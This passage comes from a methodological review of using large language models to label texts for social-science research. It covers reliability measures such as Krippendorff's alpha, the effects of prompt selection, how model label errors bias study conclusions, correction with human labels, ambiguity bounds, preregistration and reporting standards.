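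The models were better than the students at reproducing the labels of one expert, the senior researcher. Whether they were also better at recognising evaluation depends on how accurate those labels are, and no second expert coded the sentences. Some disagreements look reasonable on both sides. For the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose appreciation and the other judgement. Imamovic and colleagues suggest that several answers could be plausible. They also picked the prompt whose output best matched the senior researcher's labels, which gave the models an advantage over the students.

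The models had their own bias towards affect. They matched the senior researcher's labels for 84% to 90% of the affect sentences but only 16% to 22% of the judgement sentences. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the human nor the model labels were reliable enough to train a classifier.

The choice of human coders can considerably change the standard a model is judged against. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts, crowd workers and models. The crowd workers saw more empathy than the experts did, and their median agreement with the experts was only 0.33 on weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A model that rated like the experts would therefore look unreliable if it were compared with the crowd workers.

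### Projects without a human–human figure

Bedemariam and colleagues at Amazon started with more than 13,000 survey comments about work. A Claude model condensed them into 70 summaries of three themes each, giving every theme a name, a description and a quotation. People and five models then rated from 1 to 3 how well these parts fitted together.

On average, the models agreed with each other (ordinal alpha 0.63) somewhat more than with people (0.57). Claude 2.1 and Amazon's Titan Express reached 0.87 with each other, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people (0.60) more than with three of the other four models. Higher agreement between models is weak evidence that they were right, since models make many of the same errors. The models sometimes rated a theme as completely aligned when people had noticed that the quotation did not fit.

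Bedemariam and colleagues do not report how many people rated the summaries or how well those people agreed. An alpha of 0.60 would be good if two people also reached 0.60, but poor if they reached 0.90. The ranking of the models also depends on the type of alpha. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people more than Titan Express did on ordinal alpha (0.60 against 0.49), but less on nominal alpha (0.35 against 0.41). Sonnet matched people's ratings exactly less often, but its errors were presumably smaller.

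In the student-essay project, four coders worked in two pairs. They recorded whether each essay listed a concept, tried to define it, and defined it correctly. The coders in each pair worked independently, then settled differences by discussion. They kept no record of those differences, so nobody can calculate their reliability.

Keith and colleagues did not use alpha for the models either. They argue that a single coefficient cannot distinguish a model that consistently credits too many concepts from one that sometimes credits too many and sometimes too few. Instead, they report correlation, error and bias for the number of concepts credited to each essay. The average correlation with the human totals was 0.75 for listing concepts, 0.67 for defining them and 0.56 for defining them correctly.

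For correct definitions, the models' totals were too high by about a quarter of the maximum, or three extra concepts for a theory with 12. Reporting this bias separately was useful because correlation alone would miss it. The correlation would still be 1 if a model credited every essay with exactly three concepts too many. Interval alpha would fall, but a low alpha would not show that over-crediting was the cause. Totals can also hide errors, because wrongly crediting one concept and missing another cancel out.

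### How the projects chose their prompts

Marston and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and argue that differences in alpha therefore reflect the models, not the instructions. But the experiments with definitions and formats showed that a prompt can suit one model better than another, so another prompt might have ranked the 46 configurations differently.

Bedemariam and colleagues revised their prompt over "multiple iterations" until its results matched what they expected, and report only the final version. Readers cannot tell how many versions the team tried or how much agreement varied from one version to another. It is also unclear whether the team revised the prompt on the same 70 summaries used to calculate the final alphas.

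Selecting a prompt in this way can raise the reported alpha even if no version is better than the others. Suppose ten prompts each have a true alpha of 0.70 with a human coder on balanced yes-or-no labels. If a researcher tests all ten on the same 100 texts and reports the highest alpha, it will average about 0.81 when the prompts' chance errors are unrelated and about 0.78 when those errors have a correlation of 0.5. The reported prompt could easily pass the 0.80 threshold by luck.

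The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier version of the suicide-risk project. VERA-MH is the project's safety test, developed at Spring Health, the mental health company that employs the clinicians and most of the researchers. In a first comparison with 15 clinicians, the model gave the top rating, "best practice", in 88% of cases and the clinicians in 46%. The clinicians rated 7% as "actively damaging", a rating the model never used. The developers then revised the rubric. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits changes such as fewer questions with helping clinicians and models reach an agreement of at least 0.77.

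Revising a rubric after a failed test is good practice, and the failure here is public. But the alpha of 0.81 was measured with the revised rubric, so it is weak evidence of what another team would get from its first attempt at a safety rubric.

Two of the projects report every prompt they compared. Imamovic and colleagues tested three prompts on a separate subsample, which they excluded from the final results, and F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. However, their table and text describe the three prompts differently, so it is hard to say what made the best one better.

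Keith and colleagues tried five prompts with each of four models. The basic prompt named the concept and its theory, and each of the others added one thing: a role, the theorist's name, a definition, or grading instructions. The prompt had no significant overall effect on correlation, but it did affect bias. The models' totals were too high by 14% of the maximum with the basic prompt, 8% with a definition and 16% with grading instructions. The choice of model mattered more: the error rate per concept was 13% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 26% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

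Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, argue that ambiguity in the task limits what better prompts can achieve. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with several prompting methods on four educational datasets, and had two graduate students code 40 items from each. Alpha between the students ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. Xu and colleagues then estimated how many of a model's errors came from ambiguity, separately for errors of one step and larger ones:

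errors due to ambiguity = model's error rate × human error rate ÷ (model's error rate + human error rate)

Xu and colleagues attribute the rest of the errors to the model. Better prompts and the newer model reduced almost only these errors, which they take as support for their argument. But the formula makes this result likely whatever the prompt does. If people are wrong on 20% of items and a new prompt lowers the model's error rate from 40% to 20%, the errors attributed to ambiguity fall only from 13% to 10% of items, while those attributed to the model fall from 27% to 10%. The result would be the same if the new prompt had helped only with ambiguous items, because the formula does not account for whether people and the model were wrong about the same items.

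## Simulations and reanalyses of the effect on research results

Errors that all coders share do not lower alpha, but they can change a study's results. Suppose 30 of 100 speeches contain the security frame, and ten of those 30 are about floods. If every coder misses the frame in those ten speeches and labels the rest correctly, alpha is 1, but the study reports the frame in 20% of speeches instead of 30%.

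### Random, individual and shared errors

Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, simulated this problem. In each run, five artificial coders labelled 1,000 documents, about 20% of which contained the concept. The researchers had generated the documents, so they knew every correct label. They gave the coders three kinds of error:

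- Random errors are slips by a coder who understands the codebook but is tired or inattentive.
- Individual systematic errors come from one coder's habits, such as judging messages from a favoured party more kindly.
- Joint systematic errors are the same for all coders, for example because the codebook lacks a definition or because the coders have the same political outlook.

Over 63,000 runs, Oschatz and colleagues compared alpha with F1, calculated against the correct labels. At every level of alpha, F1 was lower when coders made the same errors. Individual systematic errors did less harm than random ones at the same alpha. Coders with different biases often disagree, which lowers alpha, but their biases partly cancel out. The paper's advice to avoid individual biases "at all costs" is therefore stricter than this result justifies.

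Oschatz and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.8 when human labels will train a classifier, a program that then labels the rest of the collection. Disagreements that seem minor in a hand-coded sample affect far more texts once the classifier has learned from them. Lower alpha also makes the observed F1 a less reliable indicator of the true F1, because the test labels contain errors too. Both problems shrink gradually as alpha rises, so 0.8 is a judgement about what is good enough. The simulation did not test how errors affect statistical conclusions, a question Oschatz and colleagues leave to future research.

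The simulation also tested the effect of keeping only the texts on which all coders agreed. With shared errors and an alpha of 0.4, the observed F1 was on average 0.15 to 0.2 higher than the true F1, and 0.5 higher in some runs. The remaining texts were the easy ones, and the test labels contained the same mistakes as the training labels. A prompted model does not need training labels, but researchers run the same risk when they choose or test a prompt only on undisputed texts, as Gilardi and colleagues and Çelebi and Penczynski did.

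### Errors related to a variable of interest

Most studies compare groups or relate labels to other variables, so it matters where the errors fall. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that accurate labels can still bias a regression, the standard method for estimating how one variable changes with another. When the label is the outcome, the bias has a simple form:

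estimated coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from a regression of the label errors on the same variable

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 speeches from each of two parties, and 20% of each party's speeches contain the security frame. One model labels every speech correctly except for 100 from party B, which it marks as containing the frame when they don't, perhaps because party B talks more about floods. A second model makes twice as many errors, but they are spread evenly. In each party, it misses the frame in 50 speeches that contain it and marks it in 50 that don't.

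| | Party A | Party B | Difference | Accuracy | Alpha with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 20% | 20% | 0 points | – | – |
| Model with errors only in party B | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 95% | 0.86 |
| Model with evenly spread errors | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 90% | 0.69 |

The model with the higher alpha produces a false difference that would be highly statistically significant with 2,000 speeches, whereas the model with the lower alpha correctly produces none.

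Evenly spread errors can still hide a real difference between the parties. If 40% of party B's speeches really contained the frame and the less accurate model had the same error rates as before, it would label 34% of them as containing it. The difference would shrink from 20 points to 14, and a small study might miss it.

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that no general accuracy figure can guarantee correct estimates for every research question, unless the model reproduces the intended labels exactly. They also used five GPT models, with nine prompts per model, to label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company. The estimated relationship between these labels and later stock returns changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the model and prompt. They found similar variation when they related the topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress to the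 bills' sponsors.

### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this on a much larger scale. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers. For each task, they ran 18 models with five to seven prompts at temperature 0, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels and the human labels gave different results at the usual 5% significance level.

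The results for GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall error rate, were:

| Result with human labels | Result with GPT-4o's labels | How often |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% |
| Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% |
| Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

Baumann and colleagues combine these into an overall error rate of 31%, assuming half of all hypotheses are true. The smallest models reached about 50%. For some models, the rate was 5% on detecting humour but above 65% on ideology, factual accuracy and framing.

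Baumann and colleagues also asked whether a dishonest researcher could get a desired result by choosing among the models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. For 98% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68%, at least one reversed it. These percentages are high partly because there were at least 90 combinations per task. Random labels produced a false difference about 8% of the time, so 90 independent sets of random labels would almost certainly produce at least one false difference too. When only the seven best models were allowed, a researcher could still produce a false difference for 70% of hypotheses and hide 68% of real differences.

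The study provides less evidence about the effect of wording alone. Baumann and colleagues report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical analysis explains. But the analysis explains only 15% of the total variation, and the only prompt features it includes are the level of detail and whether there were examples. It also holds accuracy constant, although a better prompt would presumably help by raising accuracy. The low figure therefore does not show that rewording is harmless.

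Wrong conclusions were most common when the human labels gave a p-value near 0.05, and many of them reflected only a small change in the evidence. A shift from 0.06 to 0.04, for example, counts as an error. Errors were still common further from the threshold. All 18 models are from 2025 or earlier, and more accurate models tended to produce fewer wrong conclusions, so current models may do better.

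Alpha among the human coders did not predict how often a task led to wrong conclusions. This is weak evidence that alpha is irrelevant, because Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed. Alpha was exactly 1 for most tasks where they could calculate it, so there was little variation to relate to the errors.

### Correcting estimates with human labels

Ludwig and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the texts. The researcher regresses the model's errors in this sample on the variable of interest, which gives an estimate of the bias, and subtracts it from the coefficient obtained with the model's labels. (The printed formula has a plus sign, but the accompanying text says to subtract.)

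In the two-party example, the researcher might read 100 random speeches from each party and find that the model wrongly added the frame in none of party A's and ten of party B's. The estimated bias would be 10 points, so the corrected difference would be 0. Its 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points either way, compared with 11 points if the researcher used only the 200 human labels.

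Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on samples of 5,000 bills, with human labels for 250 bills in each. Uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. Corrected estimates had little bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Results were similar with 125 human labels. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the human labels alone.

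Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic. They found that two more elaborate correction methods reduced false positives, in one case to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But these methods missed real differences far more often than mixing human and model labels without correction, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model worked best, but it still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

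The two studies are not directly comparable. A correction adds precision only if the model is accurate enough, and some of Baumann and colleagues' tasks were very hard for the models. Their comparison also favours human labels, because 1,000 labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, and they treated the conclusion from the full set of human labels as correct.

Correction also leaves researchers less to gain from trying prompts until one gives the result they want, because every prompt should lead to roughly the same corrected estimate. But it assumes that the human labels are right. If the people and the model both miss the flood speeches, comparing their labels reveals no error and the correction changes nothing.

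### Sampling over prompts, runs and models

Camuffo and colleagues propose systematically varying the model's instructions and settings. For a task with one label per text, they recommend at least three wordings of the prompt, with ten runs of each on one model. They prefer three to five wordings, with 20 runs of each, and two models from different families.

| Design | Requests per text | Requests for 5,000 speeches |
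|---|---|---|
| Minimum: 3 prompts × 10 runs × 1 model | 30 | 150,000 |
| Preferred: 3–5 prompts × 20 runs × 2 models | 120–200 | 600,000–1,000,000 |

The researcher takes the most common label for each combination of prompt and model, then combines these labels across prompts and finally across models. If the models agree poorly (a kappa below 0.6), Camuffo and colleagues suggest a statistical method that estimates each model's reliability and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. The standard version of this method assumes that coders' errors are independent, which is doubtful for language models because they share many errors.

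The design measures how much labels depend on each choice. Voting across prompts can remove some of that variation, but not a bias that every prompt and model shares. Camuffo and colleagues therefore present their protocol as a complement to correction with human labels. They also advise against using models where experts disagree because the concept itself is disputed.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

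Correction and voting both assign one label to each text. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single correct label, and propose reporting the range of results that the defensible labels allow. They call the ends of this range ambiguity-aware bounds.

Suppose that of 100 texts, 30 clearly contain a frame, 60 clearly do not, and ten are ambiguous. The share of texts containing the frame is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30 if all ten ambiguous texts are negative and 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 if all ten are positive. The study would report a share between 0.30 and 0.40.

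The range is wider when two groups are compared. Suppose party A has 20 clearly positive and ten ambiguous speeches out of 100, and party B has 30 clearly positive and ten ambiguous ones out of 100. Party A's share is then between 20% and 30%, party B's is between 30% and 40%, and party B's lead is between 0 and 20 percentage points. The extremes require every ambiguous speech from one party to be coded as positive and every ambiguous speech from the other as negative, which a consistent reading of the codebook might rule out.

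In a large collection, people cannot check every text for ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues instead estimate the share of ambiguous texts from how often several models disagree, and correct the estimate with a random sample that people have read. For example, the models might disagree on 8% of all texts. If people find 20 ambiguous texts in a sample of 200 texts, but the models disagreed on only 14, the estimate rises by 6 ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points, to 11%. The bounds on a share are then 11 points wide.

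Some evidence suggests that this substitute works. For two of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, subject specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts on which the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts on which the models were divided. Nakamura and colleagues recommend leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its disagreement may only show that it is bad at the task.

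They applied the method to 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to test which countries present climate change as a security issue. Three people reviewed 200 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Security Council, whose authority was part of the definition. The program first gave each ambiguous passage whichever label would lower the regression coefficient, then whichever would raise it. The coefficient could change sign depending on these labels. The uncorrected estimate and one corrected with human labels were both far more precise, but only because each method assigned a single label to every ambiguous passage.

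The range between the bounds will be too narrow if people overlook ambiguous texts, so Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible. If many texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to answer the question, and the codebook needs more work.

### Choosing the prompt in advance

None of these methods fully prevents a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting the most convenient one. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, models, prompts and settings before the analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers also commit to using a model that is not yet available, which means they must wait for a new one. In its test, seven configurations produced false results with an existing model, but only one of them did so with the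 first eligible model released afterwards. The method targets deliberate or careless selection, so a study that follows it could still have errors that are related to the variable of interest.

### What a study should report

An alpha of 0.80 with no further information could describe three well-trained people or one person and 20 runs of the same prompt. Drawing on the recommendations of Baumann, Nakamura, Camuffo and their colleagues, and on the problems described in earlier sections, a study should report:

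- **Texts:** how many were in the reliability sample, how the researchers selected them, how often each label occurred, and how many labels were missing or invalid for each coder.
- **People:** how many there were, what training they had, and their alpha before they discussed any disagreements.
- **Model:** the exact version, the dates of the requests, the full prompt, the temperature and reasoning settings, and how the researchers combined repeated runs.
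- **Alpha:** which coders it includes, whether it is nominal, ordinal or interval, and a confidence interval with the method used to calculate it.
- **Kinds of agreement:** separate figures for human–human, human–model, model–model and repeated-run agreement.
- **Prompt selection:** every prompt and model the researchers tried, how they chose among them, and whether they calculated the final alpha on new texts.
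- **Main result:** the estimate for each prompt and model, along with any correction or bounds.

A study that compares groups should also report human–model agreement for each group. Fang and colleagues advise including enough human-labelled texts from every group to make this possible. In the two-party example, the model whose errors were all in party B had an alpha of 0.86 with the correct labels overall, but 1.00 for party A and 0.73 for party B. The number of errors in each direction is also useful because it shows that the model overstated how often party B used the frame.

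Baumann and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the human and model labels with the analysis code. Readers who have every coder's label for every text can calculate whichever alpha they need, leave out duplicate runs and check whether the errors are related to a variable in the study.
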